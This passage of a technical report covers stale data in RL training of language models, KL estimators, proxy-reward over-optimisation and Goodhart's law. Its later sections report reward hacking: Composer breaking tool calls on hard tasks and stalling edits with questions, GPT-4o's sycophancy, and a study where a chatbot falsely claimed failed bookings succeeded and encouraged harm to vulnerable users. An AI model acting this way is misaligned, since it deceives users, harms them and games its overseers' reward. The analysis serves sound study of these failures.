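Zheng and colleagues compared data at most three updates old with data at least 256 updates old on eight mathematics benchmarks. They used each response for only one update. Their method, M2PO, replaces the fixed clipping range with a limit on the average squared logarithm of the token ratios. It excludes the most extreme tokens until the average falls to 0.04.

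| Model | GRPO, nearly fresh data | GRPO, old data | M2PO, old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.0% | 30.4% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.7% | 40.1% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.6% | 46.7% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6% | 47.0% | 52.6% |

Old data lowered GRPO's accuracy by 2.6 to 10.6 percentage points, but M2PO recovered nearly all of the loss, and in some cases more than all of it. This is strong evidence that old responses still contain useful information. However, Zheng and colleagues reported each run's best checkpoint, chosen on the same benchmarks, which would hide any later decline in accuracy.

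Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, found much less tolerance for old data. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on data 8, 16 and 32 updates old, and it collapsed after about 220, 150 and 130 updates respectively. The run with fresh data stayed stable.

Xu and colleagues also measured the angle between successive gradients. These were nearly perpendicular with fresh data, but with old data they were often strongly aligned, so the updates accumulated in a few directions. This is the closest experimental evidence for the overshoot in the clarifying-question example, although these models lost reward and accuracy across the whole task, which is more drastic than one behaviour passing its best level. To prevent the collapse, Xu and colleagues shrink the part of each gradient that lies along the previous one, and skip the update if the two are too closely aligned.

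Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the learning rate (the step size) together with the number of updates between refreshes of the generating policy. In two small Llama models, the product of the two numbers separated the stable runs from the ones that collapsed. Runs with a product of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less stayed stable, while those at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed:

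| Learning rate | Refresh every 8 updates | Every 16 | Every 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | collapse at 32 | collapse at 32 | collapse at 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | collapse at 64 | collapse at 64 | collapse at 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | stable | collapse at 160 | collapse at 160 |
| 10⁻⁷ | stable | stable | collapse at 320 |

This is consistent with the clarifying-question example, in which the number of steps times their size determined whether reward was lost. In the table, a lower learning rate sometimes only postpones the collapse. With a refresh every 32 updates, cutting the rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ made training last ten times as many updates before it failed. Reward could rise during that time, so a developer might wrongly conclude that the lower rate had solved the problem. At 8 × 10⁻⁸, training remained stable for about 1,400 updates.

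The limit does not carry over to other systems. Pan's uncorrected runs with a refresh every 64 updates had a product of 1.28 × 10⁻⁴, 40 times the level at which Song and colleagues saw collapse, yet they ended with 74–78% accuracy. Pan used an easier dataset and a different model, and stopped after 100 updates. A developer therefore has to find the limit by experiment for each model and task.

Aligned gradients may not give much warning either. In Xu and colleagues' runs, alignment rose about 40 updates before the collapse at a staleness of 8, and 70 before it at a staleness of 16. Song and colleagues found that close to the stability limit, alignment could stay as low as in a stable run and rise only when reward was about to fall. *BAPO* (2025) reports that with staler data, the model's choices also lose variety faster, so it explores fewer alternatives.

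Old data can seem more harmful than it is, partly because it may contain more hard problems. *DORA* (2026), which describes an asynchronous training system, found that 58.9% of fresh responses were correct, compared with 55.6% of responses that were one update old. Among problems of similar difficulty, the gap fell below 0.6 percentage points. Harder problems need longer responses, which are more likely to be unfinished when the weights change. The comparison covers only a one-update lag and the quality of the responses, not the effect of training on them. But the same pattern could occur in a live product, where feedback on long tasks arrives last. Discarding all old data would then remove many of the hardest tasks from training.

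These experiments used automatic graders, mostly on mathematics, so they do not show how old the data in a live loop can be before training suffers. They support Cursor's claim that off-policy training makes progress harder and raises the risk that measured reward will fall. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that a better algorithm can remove much of the harm from old data.

### Composer 2's countermeasures

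Composer 2's simulated training is asynchronous, so Cursor accepts some staleness in the data. Its main strategy for stability is to keep that staleness small. It also trains on each prompt only once, so repeated passes can't reinforce the same lucky rollouts.

Cursor also leaves out the step in standard GRPO that divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division can magnify small differences between rollouts. If seven of eight rollouts earn 1.00 and the eighth earns 0.99, perhaps because it was slightly longer, the division gives the eighth an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had failed completely and earned 0.

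After every training step, Cursor sends the new model weights to the machines generating rollouts. It sends only the changes, which compress to a few gigabytes for a model with about a trillion parameters. The machines can load the new weights in the middle of a rollout, so one rollout can contain tokens from several versions of the policy, with the later tokens coming from more recent versions. The importance weight for each token therefore has to use the probability from the version that generated that token.

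Data can be slightly off-policy even when the weights that generated it are identical to those being trained. Composer 2 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts. The machines that generate text and those that train the model calculate slightly differently, and a rounding difference can change which experts the router selects. The two systems then assign different probabilities to the same token, which adds noise to the gradient. To prevent this, Cursor records the experts selected during generation and makes the training system use the same ones, except where a recorded choice is implausible according to the training system's own router.

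Rounding in division also matters. With one low-precision number format, a faster but less exact division method made training diverge after roughly a hundred steps.

For its KL term, Cursor has to estimate the divergence from samples. Let r be the reference policy's probability for a sampled response divided by the trained policy's probability. Two possible estimators are

k₁ = −log r

k₃ = (r − 1) − log r

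Both k₁ and k₃ give the correct KL divergence on average, since r − 1 averages zero under the trained policy. Many open-source programs use k₃ because it varies less when the policies are close. If the reference policy shows a suggestion half the time and the trained policy shows it 52% of the time, the standard deviation of k₁ is about 0.04, more than 900 times that of k₃.

If the trained policy shows the suggestion 99% of the time, the comparison reverses, and the standard deviation of k₃ is 4.5, compared with 0.46 for k₁. When the policy occasionally shows nothing, r is 50 and k₃ is about 45, although the true divergence is only 0.64. Cursor chose k₁ because the variance of k₃ grows sharply as the policies diverge, which would make the estimate least reliable when the model had moved furthest from the reference.

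## How the proxy reward and the intended goal come apart

Fresh data help training find the best value of the measured reward, but that value may be the wrong target. Return to the coding agent that asks a clarifying question in a fraction x of its turns. Suppose the agent serves users best when x is 20%, but the reward ignores the time people spend answering and therefore peaks at 50%:

measured reward = −(x − 0.5)²

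intended goal = −(x − 0.2)²

The agent starts at x = 0.1, and each update adds 0.1 times the exact gradient of the measured reward, computed from fresh data.

| Updates | x | Measured reward | Intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | −0.160 | −0.0100 |
| 1 | 0.180 | −0.102 | −0.0004 |
| 2 | 0.244 | −0.066 | −0.0019 |
| 3 | 0.295 | −0.042 | −0.0091 |
| 4 | 0.336 | −0.027 | −0.0185 |

The measured reward improves at every update, but performance on the intended goal improves once and then declines. If training continues, x settles at 50%, where users are worse off than at the start.

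In *Over Optimization*, a textbook chapter on training language models from human feedback, Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, as when Tab learns from a lucky batch. An over-optimised model earns more of the proxy reward, even on new examples, but the proxy differs from the goal.

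### Error that averaging does not remove

For any response, write

U = V + X

where V is the response's value for the intended goal, U is the average proxy reward it would earn if an unlimited number of users reacted to it, and X is the difference. Because U is already an average over users, X contains no noise, only systematic error.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls a grading error systematic if some feature of the response, such as a certain word or layout, triggers it. Training can make this error larger by teaching a policy to include that feature. The paper calls an error random if, among responses of the same true quality, it is unrelated to the request or the response, so no policy can influence it.

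In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors in the reward. They trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer, and then corrupted the reward. Moderate random flips slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. Accuracy suffered much more when the grader accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but its accuracy levelled off below normal. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code and make up the output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

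The grader's error rate at the start of training was a poor guide to the outcome. Accuracy could collapse even if the grader initially accepted very few wrong answers, because training made those answers more common. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format did less harm, because the model learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect grader. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested coding models by flipping test results at random, with new flips each time a model encountered a problem. The paper acknowledges that these experiments do not represent a grader with persistent blind spots.

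### Independent, normally distributed error

Choosing responses with a high U favours both high V and high X. If V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the average goal value of responses with proxy score u is

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / ( Var(V) + Var(X) )

The fraction is the covariance of V and U divided by the variance of U, which is the slope of the line that best predicts V from U. Because X is independent of V, that covariance is Var(V).

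Suppose the goal has variance 1 and the error has variance 0.5, so two thirds of any proxy gain is real. A developer samples some responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score:

| Responses sampled | Average proxy score of the winner | Goal | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.07 | 2.05 | 1.02 |
| 10,000 | 4.72 | 3.14 | 1.57 |

The proxy overstates the goal by half, and the absolute gap widens as selection gets stronger, but the goal keeps rising. This mild failure is called regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

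Under these assumptions, a KL penalty only limits the gain, so a weaker penalty always gives a better model. If training maximises E[U] − β × KL, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(U/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. For normal distributions, this raises the average goal V by Var(V)/β and the average error X by Var(X)/β, at a KL divergence of (Var(V) + Var(X))/(2β²). With the variances above, β = 1 raises the goal by 1 at a divergence of 0.75, and β = 0.5 raises it by 2 at a divergence of 3. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove more generally in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent of the goal and neither has heavy tails, weakening the penalty raises an unbounded goal without limit.

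### Error that depends on the goal

In practice, some ways of raising the proxy also lower the quality of the response. Flattery may please users while making the advice worse. In the normal model, let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is negative when errors favour bad responses. The slope becomes

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the slope is −0.25, so each extra point of proxy reward lowers the average goal by a quarter of a point. The slope can be negative only if the error varies more than the goal, because c cannot be below −√(ab). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) derives the formula for the case where the goal varies more, and there the goal always rises with the proxy.

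For the goal to rise and then fall as selection gets stronger, the relation between proxy and goal must change, so a straight line cannot describe it. Kwa and colleagues give an example of such a change. The goal V is normally distributed with variance 1. The proxy's error is normally distributed with variance 4 for ordinary responses, those with V between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. The proxy is right on average at every level of quality.

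The average goal value is about 0.9 for responses with a proxy score of 2, but only 0.3 for those with a score of 4. Almost no response is truly worth 4, so most responses with that score are ordinary ones with a large error. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of this average for extreme scores as 0, but direct calculation gives 1, since the highest scores come mostly from responses at the top of the ordinary range. With either limit, the average goal value stops growing with the proxy score, even though the proxy is unbiased.

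### Heavy tails and KL penalties

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential, so extreme values are rare but not negligible. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error has a heavy tail, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model.

Training can raise the average proxy reward with little KL divergence from the original policy by making a few responses with extreme reward errors slightly more common. Suppose the probability of an error above x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. Training could raise their frequency to 1% while keeping the relative frequencies of all other responses the same. The average proxy reward would rise by about 15, because errors above 1,000 average 1,500, and the KL divergence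 would be about 0.15. If training instead raised the frequency of errors above a million to one in 100,000, the proxy reward would rise by the same amount with a divergence of only 0.0003. If the error is independent of the intended goal, neither change benefits users.

If the errors are instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of K can raise the average error by at most √(2K), which is 0.55 when K is 0.15 and 0.02 when K is 0.0003.

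*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. Heavy-tailed error that is independent of the goal produces the weak kind. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong kind, in which heavy-tailed error tends to be largest where the goal is smallest, so selecting for a high proxy drives the goal towards its minimum.

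Kwa and colleagues proved that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. They also tested two open reward models, which are trained to predict people's judgements, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They searched for text that would fool the larger model and found nothing extreme enough. Using the best text they found in 1% of responses would have produced a KL divergence of 13 and raised the reward by less than 0.03. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and a light-tailed reward suggests, but doesn't prove, that the error is light-tailed.

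A bounded reward removes the danger from extreme rewards. Tab's simplified reward always lies between −0.25 and +0.75. With a range of 1, a KL divergence of K can change the average reward by at most √(K/2). A reward that counted the lines of code users keep would be riskier, because one response could add thousands. But a bound does not prevent ordinary over-optimisation. It occurs in the clarifying-question example, which involves no extreme rewards, and Egashira and colleagues' models collapsed when trained on rewards of 0 and 1.

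### Measuring the rise and fall

To measure over-optimisation, a researcher needs scores for both the proxy and the goal at many points in training, and collecting that many human judgements is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, which defined the goal. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised responses against a proxy model and checked how the gold model scored them.

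They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n selection samples n responses and keeps the one that the proxy model scores highest, without changing the policy's weights. RL changes the weights. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold scores followed

best-of-n: d(a − b × d)

RL: d(a − b × log d)

where a sets the initial gain and b the strength of the decline, with separate values for each method. These formulas are fits to data, and Gao and colleagues say the RL formula probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

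The peak is where the derivative with respect to d is zero. For best-of-n, this gives a − 2bd = 0, so the gold score peaks at

d = a / (2b)

and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For RL, the derivative is a − b × log d − b, so the peak is at

d = e^(a/b − 1)

with a score of b × d. The score returns to zero at d = e^(a/b), which is always about 2.7 times as far as the peak.

Take a = 1 and b = 0.4 in the RL formula:

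| d | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0.00 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

Performance on the intended goal peaks when d is about 4.5. By 12.2, all the improvement has gone, and further training makes the model worse than it was at the start. The proxy score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d. With the same a and b, the best-of-n formula gives a peak at d = 1.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 12 responses. The improvement falls back to zero when choosing the best of about 1,400.

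Best-of-n also peaks at a much smaller KL divergence than RL in the experiments. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although RL reached a higher peak.

The gold score declined more slowly with larger proxy models. More training data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxy models were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

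Normally distributed error that is independent of the goal cannot explain these curves, because it never makes the goal fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those the proxy model was trained on. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will then write answers far longer than anyone wants. Kwa and colleagues similarly point to errors that depend on the goal, though they accept that the 2022 reward models may have had heavy tails.

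Later work found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. The RL formula fitted the curves for these methods too, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the logarithm may have no special significance.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxy models of up to 4 billion. They also prove that, if the true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the gain is at most

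σ × √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. This explains why the early gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence. It also suggests how far to optimise against a proxy: up to a divergence of roughly log(pM). Doubling the data raises that limit by only about 0.7, the logarithm of 2. In the experiments, the best achievable gold score grew roughly with √(log M) as M rose from 600 to 300,000. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses, so they did not test whether RL follows the same rule.

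### What a KL penalty can do

The clarifying-question example shows the difficulty of relying on a penalty. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance from the original policy, so approximate the penalty by λ(x − 0.1)², where λ is its strength. Training then settles at

x = (0.5 + 0.1λ) / (1 + λ)

The penalty λ only determines how far training moves the agent from asking questions in 10% of turns towards asking in 50%. With λ = 1, the agent asks in 30% of turns, which is still too many, and with λ = 10 it asks in 14%, which is too few. The best value is λ = 3, which gives 20%, but finding it requires knowing the intended goal.

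In Gao and colleagues' RL experiments, a KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier, but the score at any given KL divergence was no better than without the penalty, so the effect resembled stopping training early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Lambert, by contrast, writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance, though training may then take more steps.

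Newer results are mostly consistent with those of Gao and colleagues. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested KL penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 in training against a weak judge, and a stronger judge detected similar reward hacking at every weight. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a penalty lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1% because it preserved the original model's mix of correct and incorrect answers among those the grader accepted, which training without the penalty would have improved. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) presents KL penalties more favourably, as able to reduce reward hacking significantly, but also as restricting what the policy can learn.

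A penalty for moving away from the original policy doesn't change the reward, so training still pushes the policy towards the wrong target, even if it stays close to the original. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives this as a reason to correct the reward instead, and notes that some recent large-scale training has dropped the penalty.

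### Rubrics and an independent judge

For open-ended tasks such as medical advice, developers often write a list of criteria for each request, called a rubric, and have a language model judge which criteria a response meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on a separate set of 1,000 medical requests with rubrics written by physicians, and had both the training judge and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the answers. The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much, which made it too expensive for training.

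The training judge's score and the stronger judge's score both rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then began to fall, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

If the stronger judge were stricter by a fixed amount, its curve would be lower but would still rise with the other judge's. Yang and colleagues cannot rule out that its errors changed as the policy's style changed. However, the answers are evidence of reward hacking. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which can satisfy a criterion such as "well-organized" while containing little information. Both judges applied the same test rubrics, so the experiment would not detect any fault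 in the rubrics.

Yang and colleagues' remedy is rubric dropout, which leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step. They score all the responses to a request on the same remaining criteria, because otherwise a response could score higher just by being judged on easier ones. Tests always use the full rubric.

Suppose one response beats the average by 10 points on a single criterion, and another beats it by 1 point on each of ten criteria. If training drops each criterion with probability f, each response keeps an average lead of 10(1 − f) points. The variance of each lead is f(1 − f) times the sum of the squared leads on each criterion. At f = 0.5, both average leads are 5, but the standard deviation is 5 for the first response and 1.6 for the second. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns an unreliable reward. The trick still raises the reward on average, so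 dropout should slow reward hacking more than prevent it. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition and do not claim to have established it.

The results for the 8-billion-parameter model fit that expectation. The later scores are averages over steps 400 to 600, all from the stronger judge:

| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, later | Science, peak | Science, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
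| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout hardly changed the peak medical score, but scores fell less afterwards. On science, the run with half the criteria dropped still lost 16.4 points by step 600. Dropping about 60% of the medical criteria gave a slightly worse result than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters.

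Rubrics often repeat the same requirement in different words. If three criteria reward the same trick and training drops each one independently half the time, all three are gone only one time in eight. Block dropout groups similar criteria and drops each group as a unit, so the trick goes unrewarded half the time. Models trained with it scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than those trained with ordinary dropout across the two subjects and three model sizes.

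Most of these figures come from single training runs, and the one repeated comparison suggests that the smaller gains may be due to chance. Two runs of ordinary dropout on medicine with a 4-billion-parameter model scored 23.1% and 26.2%, a difference larger than any medical gain in the table. In the earlier pair of runs, block dropout did worse than ordinary dropout. The science gains of 6 to 7 points are more convincing.

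### Live users

These experiments all used a fixed judge or a fixed gold model, and none trained on live users. When users react directly to a new kind of response, no reward model has to predict their reaction, which removes the cause to which Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline. But over-optimisation can also come from the gap between what people reward and what they want. Their set-up leaves this gap out, while a live loop has it in full, so their values of a and b can't be used to estimate where the quality of a live product would peak.

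Some live systems do train a reward model on users' reactions, as Meta did to predict Love reactions, and can retrain it as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculate the benefit by assuming that each new reward model is as good around the current policy as the first was around the original. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, each stage adds (d/k)(a − b × log(d/k)), and the total is

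d(a − b × log d + b × log k)

so k stages add b × d × log k. In the example with a = 1 and b = 0.4, a single stage gains nothing by d = 12.2, while four stages would gain about 6.8. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the stages become very short. In simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation shrank with each round, but the improvements levelled off after three rounds and never eliminated it. Retraining can correct a model that misjudges users' reactions. It cannot correct reactions that are themselves misleading, because they are what the new model learns to predict.

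Users also change during training. They may learn to check the agent's work more carefully, or come to trust it and stop reading it. The same acceptance rate can then reflect different quality. The KL divergence can also shift when the weights haven't changed, because it is an average over the requests users make.

Developers also change the reward code to close loopholes or adjust priorities. If users accept 40% of Tab's suggestions, raising the reward's threshold from 25% to 35% would cut the average reward per suggestion from 0.15 to 0.05, even if the model and its users stayed the same. A graph of measured reward over several months can therefore include values that are not comparable.

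Developers can use such changes to remove a source of error once they know about it. Lambert expects them to make more use of implicit feedback, such as a user regenerating an answer or closing the tab, but warns that RL becomes more likely to exploit a reward as developers make it more specific. Each correction gives the policy a new reward to optimise, which may have different errors.

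## What models have learned to exploit in user feedback

Composer's live training has produced two published cases of reward hacking, in which a model gains proxy reward through behaviour that does not serve the intended goal. Both cases, which Cursor found and fixed, depended on gaps in how it turned users' reactions into rewards, so the model did not need to convince a user that bad work was good.

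### Composer's broken tool calls

Composer reads files and runs terminal commands by calling tools, and it sometimes writes an invalid call that the software cannot execute. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls, so these calls never received a negative reward. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

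The training rule can produce this behaviour without any plan on the model's part. Suppose that on some hard task the policy has only two actions, a valid attempt and a broken call. A softmax function turns two adjustable weights, v and b, into probabilities:

P(valid) = e^v / (e^v + e^b)

P(broken) = e^b / (e^v + e^b)

If q is P(broken), the gradient of log P(valid) is q for the weight v and −q for the weight b. A reward of −1 for a failed valid attempt reverses both signs, so the update lowers v and raises b. Because the two probabilities must sum to 1, the broken call becomes more likely, even though the training data contain no broken calls and no reward for one.

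Successful attempts have the opposite effect. If a valid attempt earns +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, its average reward is 2p − 1. Discarding broken calls changes the gradient in the same way as giving them zero reward, so they become more likely whenever p is below 50%. The table shows what happens at p = 10% if the policy starts with 5% broken calls and each update follows the average gradient with a step size of 1.

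| Updates | Broken calls, if discarded | Broken calls, if scored −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 14% | 4.2% |
| 15 | 38% | 3.9% |
| 20 | 79% | 3.7% |
| 30 | 95% | 3.2% |

On a task with an 80% chance of success, a valid attempt earns 0.6 on average, and training makes a broken call less likely. A model that can tell hard tasks from easy ones therefore learns to break its calls only on the hard ones, as Composer did. Tab's designers deliberately gave their model an action worth zero, which was to show nothing. Cursor accidentally gave Composer a similar option by discarding examples.

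A baseline would not have prevented this. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged only if the developer subtracts it for every action, including those the pipeline discards. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns 0, and the baseline is 0.6, the average over all tasks. No reward is negative, but after the subtraction a valid attempt with a 10% chance of success scores −0.5 on average, so the discarded call gains probability again.

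Discarding examples also makes the success rate look better, just as declining hard requests raises the keep rate.

Cursor's fix was to include broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call is penalised by −1, as in the last column of the table, a valid attempt is better whenever it has any chance of success. If the penalty were only −0.5, a broken call would still be better on tasks with less than a 25% chance of success.

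### Composer's clarifying questions

Part of Composer's reward depends on the edits it makes. Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues write that a quirk in the reward function kept this incentive from reversing, and that the editing rate would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward to stabilise the behaviour.

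Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous and to avoid editing too eagerly, so it could not penalise every question the way it had penalised every broken call. The reward has to make asking worthwhile in some situations but not in others.

A reward of zero for asking would not by itself stop a model from editing. Under Tab's reward, silence is better only when the chance of acceptance is below 25%, so the model keeps making its more promising suggestions. Jackson and colleagues do not describe the quirk that removed this kind of limit in Composer, but a moving average could have this effect. Suppose a developer scores each edit relative to the average of recent edits and gives every question zero. Requests come in four equally common types, for which users would keep 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of the edits. The average is 60%, so edits of the two worst types score below zero and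 questions replace them. The average of the remaining edits is then 80%, so the 70% type also falls below zero and the agent edits only for the best type. Users now keep 90% of the edits the agent makes, up from 60%, but they get a useful edit on only 22.5% of their requests.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known failure linked to user feedback was an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear, and users liked this behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

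The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

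OpenAI gives no weights, but a hypothetical example shows how changes that are safe individually can fail in combination. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.2 above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.3 higher. If only one new signal is added, with a quarter of the total weight, the candid answer still leads by 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. If both are added, each with a quarter of the weight, the flattering answer leads by 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05.

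Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Those tests measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they could not independently check a reward that included thumbs ratings. None of the evaluations OpenAI required for release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users.

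In a New York Times report, syndicated in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four employees said that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected because it found HH too sycophantic, according to The Decoder's summary of the report. OpenAI, however, wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy.

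By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

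OpenAI calls its explanation of the causes an early assessment. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, each with new post-training. Users' ratings therefore reached the model through occasional retraining, rather than within hours as in Cursor's live loop.

Later research disagrees about how much of a model's sycophancy comes from training on people's preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives the usual explanation. If people reward answers that match their own premises, a reward model learns to score agreement highly, and training a model against that reward makes it agree more, even with false premises. In tests on several models and datasets, the bias in the reward predicted which way the model's behaviour would drift.

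*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three benchmarks to measure sycophancy at each training stage of three openly documented models. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

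These results show that a model can be sycophantic before anyone rates its answers. They are less useful for explaining GPT-4o, where the question is why one version became noticeably more sycophantic than the last. A new reward signal could cause such a change even if most of the previous version's sycophancy came from earlier training. The example answers used in the update could also have contributed, since OpenAI's post-training includes supervised fine-tuning as well as RL.

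### Simulated users who reward harm

Months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a chatbot trains repeatedly on user feedback and harmful behaviour can earn good ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. In each round, the current model talked to simulated users, another language model supplied the users' ratings, and the researchers trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially high or low ratings. Like Cursor's loop, this method uses fresh data from the current policy.

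Researchers trained a chatbot on user ratings in four kinds of conversation. In one, a user asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot claimed that the booking had succeeded, carried on as if it had not yet tried, or discouraged the user from travelling. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when users wanted encouragement. In the other two, it learned to agree with extreme political opinions and to leave out the drawbacks of harmful actions that users were considering.

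Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy users reward good advice and only a vulnerable 2% reward encouragement. The chatbot learned to behave badly with the 2% and properly with everyone else. In the basic version, the descriptions of the 2% implied that they were gullible, but the effect persisted without that cue.

A small minority can have this effect because the model can behave differently with different users. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and encouraging harm gains 1 point of reward from each of them and loses 1 from anyone else. If the model cannot tell them apart, encouraging everyone changes the average reward by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96. If it can, encouraging only the vulnerable users adds 0.02. The model may learn this behaviour slowly, since only one conversation in 50 is with a vulnerable user, but the behaviour increases the average reward however small the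 group is.

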